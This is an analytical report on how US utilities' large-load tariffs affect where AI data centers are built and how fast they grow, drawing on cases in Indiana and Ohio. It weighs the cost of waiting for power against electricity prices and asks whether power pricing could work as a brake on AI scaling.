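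Indiana also offered Amazon up to $98 million in other credits and training grants for New Carlisle, according to IEDC's *Gov. Holcomb announces Amazon Web Services plans to invest $11B* (2024). That is less than one year of the GS-5 increase, so the sales tax exemption is the part of the package most likely to influence a choice between states. But other states offer exemptions too, so Indiana's may do little more than keep the state competitive.

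Local governments have their own financial reasons to compete for training sites. Crusoe says its Abilene campus will eventually pay the equivalent of as much as 32 percent of the city's budgeted property tax revenue for 2025. Nearby residents can be harder to persuade. Lordstown, Ohio, where SoftBank plans one of the smaller Stargate sites, has banned future data centers, and changing a tariff's contract length or collateral requirements would not remove that ban. The Michigan site has also met opposition.

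### Indiana under a strict tariff

Indiana is the best available test of whether strict tariff terms drive companies away, because Amazon has continued to expand there. The tariff cannot have influenced Amazon's original choice of New Carlisle. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the first land clearing to February 2024, and the state announced the project in April. Indiana Michigan Power did not ask regulators to approve its large-load terms until 19 July, according to Inskeep, who testified for the consumer group Citizens Action Coalition.

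Amazon still had some leverage, because the state had said the project depended on long-term energy agreements. In November 2024, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the consumer advocates reached a settlement with the utility (Indiana Capital Chronicle, *Ratepayer advocates hail ‘landmark’ settlement with data centers, utility company*, 2024). The settlement shortened the minimum contract from the 20 years the utility had proposed to 12, plus a ramp-up period of up to five years.

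The settlement covers single sites of at least 70 MW and companies whose sites total at least 150 MW, Utility Dive reports. Its terms therefore apply to a 100 MW data center, since the 150 MW threshold given earlier is only the company-wide one. The settlement left the division of costs among customer classes to later cases, so Amazon accepted a long commitment without knowing exactly what its power would cost.

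Amazon kept building after regulators approved the terms. The campus had seven buildings operating in June 2025 and 18 by October 2026, and Epoch AI expects another 14 in 2028. This is fairly weak evidence that the tariff had no effect, because abandoning a half-built campus would have been very expensive.

A second Amazon project in the state is more informative. Amazon plans to spend $15 billion on data centers in the territory of another Indiana utility, NIPSCO, and says they will need 2.4 gigawatts. Yussman (2026) writes that their special contract runs 15 years from January 2027, three years longer than the minimum under Indiana Michigan Power's tariff. Energy-Storage.news' *Indiana utility to deliver 1.6GWh BESS for Amazon’s data center expansion* reports that Amazon will fund the gas plants and batteries built to serve the data centers. State regulators approved the contract on 17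 June 2026, according to Baystreet's *NiSource Down While Making Inroads in Indiana*.

GenCo, a NIPSCO affiliate, will own the new plants and sell their power only to NIPSCO. This resembles the firewall that consumer advocates had wanted from Indiana Michigan Power. Amazon says other customers will save $1 billion over the life of the contract. Amazon's willingness to pay for entire power plants is good evidence that strict terms don't scare off large companies.

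Amazon chose a different utility for the new sites, so the contract does not prove that the company was indifferent to Indiana Michigan Power's tariff. Local politics may also have mattered. Construction Owners' *Amazon to invest $15B in Indiana data centers* reports that the council president of St. Joseph County, which includes New Carlisle, said the new development would not be in the county.

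Google has stayed on Indiana Michigan Power's tariff in Fort Wayne. It agreed to supply the utility with generating capacity from its own portfolio, according to an April order of the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026).

Some evidence suggests that rates do affect where companies build. The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2024) described a special rate that Duke Energy Indiana had negotiated with a data center company. The order calls the terms "materially essential" to the company's decision to choose Indiana. A utility and a customer seeking approval for a special rate have an obvious reason to say so, and nobody can observe what the company would have done without the rate. But the claim is plausible for a smaller project, because a company looking for 50 MW has far more sites to choose from than one looking for a gigawatt.

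### Projects that moved or withdrew

The clearest move across a state line involved air permits rather than a tariff. After residents and officials in Memphis objected to xAI's turbines, the company bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, but kept the chips in Tennessee. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that the plant is 6 miles from Colossus 2 and that Mississippi regulators let xAI run turbines there for a year without a permit.

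The dispute continued after the move. Civil rights and environmental groups sued over the Mississippi turbines in April 2026, and in May they asked for an emergency order to shut them down. The company replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. By choosing speed over a utility contract, it had avoided a 12- or 14-year payment commitment but taken on the risk that a court would cut off its power.

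OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the Abilene campus to 2.1 GW and decided to put that capacity elsewhere, although Texas has comparatively lenient terms for large loads. Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900 MW site. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* says that Nvidia and Meta had also reportedly shown interest. A developer with a powered site can evidently find another user quickly.

Ohio and Virginia, which have some of the strictest tariff terms, are tied for second in Epoch AI's count of AI data centers. This is little evidence of how tariffs affect where labs build, because many of the sites predate the tariffs and Virginia's GS-5 has not yet taken effect. Measured AI reports in *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* that Meta broke ground in New Albany in 2017 and later turned the campus into a training site.

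Any effect of tariffs on where labs build is hard to see because of the delay between choosing a site and using it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the time from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt at between 1 and 3.6 years, and a company must find land and arrange power before that. Companies therefore chose most of the sites operating today in 2024 or earlier. The sites they choose in 2027 will be a much better test.

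Applications may fall after a utility adopts a strict tariff even if no training sites move, because deposits and exit fees discourage duplicate requests for the same campus. A convincing test would have to follow individual projects and find out where they were built.

### Whether states soften their terms to compete

States compete for data centers, but whether competition has weakened their tariffs is hard to show. Louisiana is the closest to a documented case, because its commission sped up approval of the power plants for Meta's Hyperion data center after Entergy warned that Meta might go elsewhere. The pressure affected how carefully regulators reviewed the deal, and perhaps also its terms.

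Texas dropped a proposed non-refundable fee in September, when it had far more applicants than it could connect, so it probably wasn't afraid of losing data centers. Lobbying by developers, or concern about delays outside the developers' control, is a more plausible explanation. In Indiana, the companies negotiated the shorter contract with the utility and consumer groups. Amazon could have threatened to leave, but the final terms were still strict enough that the consumer advocates celebrated them.

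A state with spare power plants has good reason to offer easier terms. But if a state has to build new plants, offering those terms would mean taking on decades of costs to attract companies that care more about how soon they can connect. It can also compete with tax exemptions, which keep those costs off electricity customers, although taxpayers then give up the revenue.

### Sites outside the United States

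Access to power also limits where labs can build abroad. Qu and colleagues cite reports of projects waiting more than ten years for a grid connection in Britain. A discount on electricity there would be worth little to a training lab unless it came with a faster connection. Chen and colleagues project that data centers in Ireland could need the equivalent of nearly half the country's generating capacity by 2030, which leaves little room for a gigawatt campus at any price.

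In Qu and colleagues' model, about 90 percent of the data center capacity that moves to China can connect to the public grid, because China has recently added a great deal of transmission and generation. In the Nordic countries, more than 60 percent of new capacity generates its own power, because cheap renewable energy and land make that economical.

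## Whether electricity pricing slows AI scaling

Today's large-load tariffs raise the price of electricity too little to slow AI scaling noticeably. Electricity accounts for about 7 percent of the cost of a 1 GW data center, and moving from Dominion's GS-4 rate to GS-5 adds 1.2 percent to the total cost. A company with a fixed budget would therefore buy about 1.2 percent less computing. The largest AI site has doubled in size every ten months since mid-2024, and at that pace the industry makes up that shortfall in about five days.

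Waiting for power matters far more than its price, because the size of the largest AI training run more than doubles in a year. A tariff can also slow construction by requiring collateral, which may tie up capital years before a site earns any money.

### What a month without power costs

Newkirk and colleagues put delay and price on the same scale. They add up the rent that a site's chips could have earned before the site has power:

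value of lost computing = number of GPUs × idle hours × rental price per GPU-hour

They then treat that sum as another cost of the power supply:

speed-adjusted cost per kilowatt-hour = (construction + operation + value of lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

Both the costs and the electricity are totals over the project's life, with later years discounted at 7 percent.

If an Nvidia H100 rents for $2.40 an hour, a company with 100,000 idle GPUs forgoes about $175 million a month in rental income. With cooling, the same GPUs draw roughly 100 MW, which costs $70 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. One month of delay therefore costs as much as two and a half years of electricity.

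The study compares the grid with on-site gas plants and solar panels with batteries at 4,317 locations in the continental United States. It assumes that a solar site takes two years to build, a gas plant about four, and a grid connection between two and a half and five, depending on the region. The grid is usually cheapest if the study ignores the lost computing. The table shows how often each option is cheapest when the study includes it.

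| Cheapest option | Gas plant takes four years | Gas plant takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| Solar with batteries | 85% of locations | 55% |
| On-site gas | Almost none | 35% |
| Grid connection | 15% | 9% |

The best solar design runs the panels, batteries and chips on direct current, which avoids several conversions and costs 18 percent less on average than the usual alternating-current design. Its power still costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in the Permian Basin of West Texas, so a 100 MW site would pay about $166 million a year more than at 8 cents. That extra cost comes to $1.9 billion over 25 years, discounted at 7 percent, and the chips could earn that much in 11 months. The grid is the better choice in places such as East Texas and Georgia, where industrial power costs less than 6 cents and a connection takes about three years.

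#### Whether the chips would really sit idle

The calculation assumes the company has already bought the chips and has nowhere to plug them in. A company that knew it had to wait several years would order them later or install them elsewhere, so it would lose only the profit from the chips, not the full rent. If owning and running an H100 costs $2.00 an hour, the profit is 40 cents an hour, and a company with 100,000 GPUs loses $29 million for each month of delay.

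That still equals the cost of five months of electricity, or more than two years of the GS-5 increase, so delay remains much more expensive than the tariff. The case for solar is weaker. In the median location, solar is a better choice than the grid only if an hour on one GPU is worth more than $1.61, and at 40 cents the grid would be better in most places.

Newkirk and colleagues call the rental price a floor on the value of chip time, because a lab that gets less value from its chips could rent them out. That is right for a lab that has chips but no power, and a lab racing its competitors may value the time above the rental price. The floor doesn't apply to a lab that hasn't ordered the chips yet.

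The waiting times are also uncertain because the study bases them on how long power plants, not data centers, waited to connect from 2018 to 2023. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) puts the median wait for a power plant at 55 months in 2023, up from less than 20 in 2005. Some data centers connect much faster. Others will take longer than the model assumes, including those that applied to AEP Ohio in 2025. The study also leaves out grid upgrades data centers might have to pay for, which makes the grid look too cheap.

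Companies have not built what the model recommends. None of the seven large campuses described earlier relies mainly on solar power, and most planned on-site generation would burn gas. The model assumes that a developer can acquire hundreds or thousands of acres without delay, and some of the protective equipment for direct current is not yet on the market. Companies' choices support the claim that they value speed more than cheap power, but not the claim that solar is the way to get that speed.

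### The AEP Ohio case

AEP Ohio offers the best evidence of what happens when a utility asks data centers to commit money before it builds for them. In March 2023 it stopped signing new data center customers in central Ohio, where it had run out of capacity on the lines that bring power into the region. The law firm Vorys says the utility used the pause to study the effect of 30,000 MW of expected new demand. The utility's total peak demand in recent years was between 8,000 and 10,500 MW, and it had already signed data center contracts for another 12,219 MW.

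AEP Ohio proposed a special tariff in May 2024, and two rival settlements followed in October. According to the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO, 2025), Microsoft, Amazon, Google, the Data Center Coalition, several energy companies and a manufacturers' group signed one. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart signed the other.

The technology companies' version would have covered all energy-intensive customers above 50 MW, not only data centers. News From The States reports that it had lower minimum charges, a gentler ramp and an easier exit. The two versions also assigned the risk of a late connection differently, according to the commission's order, which Walmart (2025) attached to a filing in Florida. The companies' version fixed the contract's end date, so a two-year delay would have shortened the customer's commitment by two years. Under AEP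 Ohio's version, the contract begins when power arrives, and a customer who wants a shorter term after a delay has to ask the commission.

On 9 July 2025 the commission adopted AEP Ohio's version by a vote of 5–0, according to PUCO's minutes. WYSU (2025) reports that the Data Center Coalition said it was "very disappointed". But the same order required AEP Ohio to end its 28-month pause, so developers that wanted to build in central Ohio could now seek service under a strict tariff instead of being refused outright.

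AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* gives the terms:

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Coverage | New data centers and expansions of 25 MW or more |
| Contract length | Eight years plus a ramp of up to four |
| Ramp | At least 50%, 65%, 80% and 90% of full capacity in years one to four |
| Minimum demand charge | 60% of contract demand at 25 MW, rising to 85% at about 117 MW |
| Exit | Allowed five years after the ramp ends, for three years of minimum charges |
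| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges over the contract, with an exemption for companies with strong credit and plenty of cash |
| Cancellation before service begins | The customer repays all construction costs |
| Study fee | $10,000 to $100,000 |

The customer also repays the construction costs if it delays the project by more than a year. It has to name a site and show that it owns, leases or has an option on the land.

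#### From 30,000 MW to 5,642 MW

| Date | What developers had to do | Requests remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tariff | Ask for power | 30,000 MW |
| September 2025 | Control a site and pay for a study | 13,023 MW |
| Early 2026 | Sign a contract | 5,642 MW |

Tomich (2026) reports in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* that the original requests came from 50 customers. Zach Miller of AEP Ohio told Tomich that the tariff was meant to separate real projects from "tire kickers". Evans reports in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* that the utility still expects to connect almost 18,000 MW of data centers by 2035, counting the older contracts. That is far more than all its customers combined use today.

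About 70 percent of the decline came when developers had to control a site and pay the study fee. A fee of at most $100,000 is trivial for a data center that will cost billions, so most developers who did not pay it probably had no firm project, though some may have read the tariff and decided they could not meet the later terms.

The second drop, of about 7,400 MW, is much harder to interpret. In a letter of 7 November 2025, AEP Ohio (2025) told the remaining customers that it could not serve any of their 36 sites until about the end of 2031. All of them needed a new high-voltage line from Indiana or a similar project. Another 4,353 MW in central Ohio needed a second regional upgrade, which the utility did not expect before 2033.

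Customers learned these dates shortly before they had to decide whether to sign. A developer might have declined to sign because of the 12-year commitment, the collateral or the six-year wait, but it is impossible to tell which from the totals.

#### Real projects or duplicates

National figures suggest that most of the lost requests were speculative or duplicates. McKinsey's *Powering AI* puts requests from large loads at nine times the new data center demand that the firm expects by 2030. Some requests are duplicates, and others are for projects that developers hope to sell once they have a grid connection. If eight of every nine requested megawatts are unlikely to materialize by then, an 81 percent decline in Ohio is not surprising.

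The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which has appealed the tariff to the state's supreme court, says AEP Ohio exaggerated the problem. Its president told Evans that the utility never used the 30,000 MW figure as a planning forecast. A presentation from the utility's parent company, AEP (2025), partly supports this, since AEP's September forecast to PJM included only new Ohio projects that had paid for a study. But more than half of that load later failed to sign, so even the smaller forecast may have been much too high, unless AEP had already discounted it.

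In 2026, the commission's staff also found that AEP Ohio had counted some data center demand more than once when it proposed new transmission charges, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (2026). The double counting is evidence of careless forecasting, but it does not show how many requests on the 30,000 MW list were duplicates, because the forecasts behind those charges are separate from that list.

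McKinsey estimates that American data centers are adding almost 30,000 MW of demand a year, so even if all 7,400 MW in the second drop were real projects that the tariff stopped, the loss would be about a quarter of one year's additions. Those projects also would not have received power until the early 2030s, and some developers probably took them to other utilities.

Large projects have since come to Ohio despite the tariff. AEP's contracted large loads across all its utilities rose by 22 percent to 84 gigawatts, mainly because of a 10.4-gigawatt data center that SB Energy is developing in Ohio (Howland, 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). That project alone is almost twice the total load developers had signed for under the new tariff by early 2026. It appears to be SoftBank's Flagship campus, which comes with about 10.2 gigawatts of gas-fired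 generation (Howland, 2026, *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*).

### Whether tariffs help serious projects

If a tariff removes projects that were never going to open, the others can get power sooner. AEP Ohio, for example, assigned customers to the 2031 or 2033 group by their place in the queue and promised in its letter to consider moving later projects forward if earlier ones did not sign.

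The planned line from Indiana could serve about 8,670 MW of the projects AEP Ohio studied, but developers signed for only 5,642 MW. Many customers with a 2033 date might therefore get power in 2031, depending on where they are and what other utilities connect. At the rental price used by Newkirk and colleagues, opening a year earlier would be worth about $2.1 billion per 100,000 GPUs.

Phantom projects cause problems beyond one utility's queue. McKinsey says they can interfere with orders for electrical equipment and complicate planning. When a power plant leaves the queue, the grid operator may have to restudy the projects behind it. Works in Progress describes a wind farm that was already running when such a restudy raised its share of upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million. Data centers whose studies depend on each other could face similar unexpected increases.

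Higher entry requirements don't always shorten the queue for grid connections. Works in Progress notes that grid operators have raised deposits and required proof of land for new power plants, but the backlog has still grown. It proposes auctioning places in a faster study process so that the projects that gain most from an early connection go first.

AEP Ohio's tariff removes developers who will not commit and serves the others in the order they applied. A customer can transfer up to 25 percent of its capacity to another data center, but neither may pay the other for it beyond certain costs. This discourages developers from reserving power to resell it, but it also prevents a lab that urgently needs power from buying a place from one that could wait. An auction would fix that, but it would favor the companies with the most money even more than collateral requirements do.

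### The burden on smaller developers

AEP Ohio requires collateral only from customers with weaker credit or less cash. They must post half of the minimum charges for the whole contract within 30 days of signing. A customer is exempt if it is rated at least A- by S&P and A3 by Moody's and holds more than ten times the collateral in cash.

Suppose a 500 MW campus signs a 12-year contract, and its minimum charges cover only transmission, at the $138,800 per megawatt that PJM lists for AEP's zone. The minimum is $59 million a year once the campus reaches full size and about $640 million over the contract, so the collateral is $320 million. To be exempt from posting it, the company would need the required credit ratings and more than $3.2 billion in cash.

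A developer that borrowed the $320 million at 12 percent would pay $38 million a year in interest. If it signed in early 2026 for power at the end of 2031, it would pay more than $200 million in interest before it had any power. A letter of credit would probably cost less, but a bank would want security from a weak borrower too. The tariff's collateral requirement would cost the developer far less if the utility could connect the site in a year.

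The rule is reasonable as protection for other customers, because a company with billions in cash is less likely to leave its bills unpaid. AEP Ohio also softens the tariff for small projects. Data centers below 25 MW are exempt, and a 50 MW site has a minimum of only 72.5 percent. A developer can also avoid the collateral if a company with strong enough finances co-signs the contract.

That last option favors large technology companies, because a developer may need one as a tenant before it can afford to reserve power. McKinsey says most projects without a tenant are still good-faith efforts, so a tariff that filters out speculators will also stop some developers who would have built something useful.

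The largest companies did not welcome this advantage in Ohio. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the settlement with easier terms, even though they could probably meet the conditions for an exemption. Even with an exemption, they would owe the minimum charges, which evidently mattered more to them than keeping smaller rivals out.

Large-load tariffs probably have only a small effect on frontier training. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from other companies, so it would hurt them if those companies could not build data centers. But a developer with a frontier lab as its tenant can usually find investors or a co-signer. The tariffs mainly burden smaller cloud companies and developers who build before finding tenants.

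### Chips, memory and local opposition

Power is scarce enough that many AI executives describe it as the main limit on growth. Works in Progress quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that "every data center in the future will be power-limited". McKinsey calculates that the United States will be 30 to 55 gigawatts short of generating capacity by 2030. It starts with 40 gigawatts of spare capacity and 100 gigawatts of committed new plants, then subtracts 50 to 75 gigawatts of retirements and 120 gigawatts of demand growth.

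Higher electricity prices cannot quickly close that gap when the equipment is scarce. AEP's Bill Fehrman called gas turbines "a scarce resource" and said they would become more valuable (Howland, 2026, *AEP secures 13 GW of gas turbines*). AEP secured 13 gigawatts of turbines, equal to about a quarter of all turbine orders in 2025.

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Since then, companies have kept doubling the size of the largest sites by generating their own power or paying for new plants, which supports that view. It is still compatible with the common view that power is a major bottleneck, because a shortage can raise costs and delay many projects without stopping the few with the most money.

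A shortage of chips can hold back AI even where power is plentiful, so cheap electricity is of limited use to a company that cannot buy enough of them. China has abundant energy, but Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of the country's largest AI data centers has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

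Memory has also become scarce. The research firm IDC finds that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). A 2 percent rise in server prices costs a 1 GW site as much as moving to GS-5, and a memory shortage can easily raise server prices by more than that.

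#### Bans and delays from local opposition

A local ban can stop a project even if its developer could afford any tariff. McKinsey reports that community opposition postponed 4 gigawatts of data centers in the first quarter of 2026. The industry builds almost 30 gigawatts a year, so that is more than half of an average quarter's construction. But developers may still build these projects later or elsewhere, so the effect on total growth may be smaller. The ban in Lordstown, Ohio, for example, applies to one town, while Governor Abbott's pause on new connections covered Texas.

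A strict tariff might reduce some of this opposition by assuring residents that they won't pay for a data center's power lines, though there is little evidence of this yet. Residents also object to noise, pollution and land use, which a tariff doesn't address.

A tariff could worsen local opposition if it leads a developer to install gas turbines instead of using the grid. That choice led to the disputes over xAI's turbines near Memphis and the original plans for Project Jupiter, although both developers made it mainly to avoid a long wait for a grid connection, not to avoid a tariff.

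Mytton argues in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the main uncertainty is now which limit will determine how much of the planned demand becomes real. Mytton compares estimates of American data centers' electricity use in 2030, which range from 383 to 793 terawatt-hours. A tariff that changes the price by 1 or 2 cents per kilowatt-hour is unlikely to explain much of that gap.

### How much progress depends on more power

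Limiting electricity would slow the growth of AI capabilities less than the growth of data centers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Even a much higher power price would hardly have affected them, given the earlier estimate of $7 million of electricity for a run of that size.

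The power used for frontier training has doubled about once a year. Epoch AI reports that AI hardware also gets about 40 percent more efficient each year, which adds half a doubling of training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms add a gain of about sixfold a year, or 2.6 doublings. On these figures, effective training compute doubles about four times a year, and more power accounts for only one of those doublings.

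That estimate is rough and probably understates the importance of power. Researchers need a lot of computing to find and test better algorithms, so an electricity shortage would eventually slow that work too. Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But a lab with a fixed power supply could keep improving its models for some time.

### What a deliberate brake would need

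Today's large-load tariffs are not meant to slow AI. Jenifer French, the chair of Ohio's utilities commission, said its tariff order would let data centers "continue to thrive" while protecting other customers. A government that wanted to slow AI through electricity prices would have to charge far more.

An electricity charge would have to double the total cost of a data center to halve the computing that a fixed budget buys. For a 1 GW site that costs $8.5 billion a year and uses 7.09 terawatt-hours, the charge would be about $1.20 per kilowatt-hour, or 14 times the assumed price of its power. At the recent rate of growth, that would set the largest sites back by only ten months. If chips kept getting 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, the charge's cost per unit of computing would halve in about two years unless the government raised the charge.

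The charge would also have to cover power that data centers generate themselves. Otherwise companies would leave the grid, as some already do to save time. It would have to apply across the country and probably abroad, because training can run almost anywhere with enough power and chips. Regulators would need a way to tell AI computing from other uses. A charge on every kilowatt-hour would also raise the cost of answering users as well as training models.

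A utility commission could not easily impose such a charge, because it normally has to base rates on the cost of service. A legislature would probably have to pass a tax.

The most prominent proposals to slow AI in late 2026 do not rely on electricity prices. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, as Reason reports in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Both proposals target what companies develop, so companies would not be able to avoid them with better algorithms, as they could a tax on power.

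If a government wanted to use the grid to slow AI scaling, refusing connections would be much more effective than raising rates. For 28 months, AEP Ohio's pause kept new data centers in central Ohio from signing a contract, which no plausible price increase would have done. But developers with enough money could still build their own power plants, so a refusal would slow smaller developers most.
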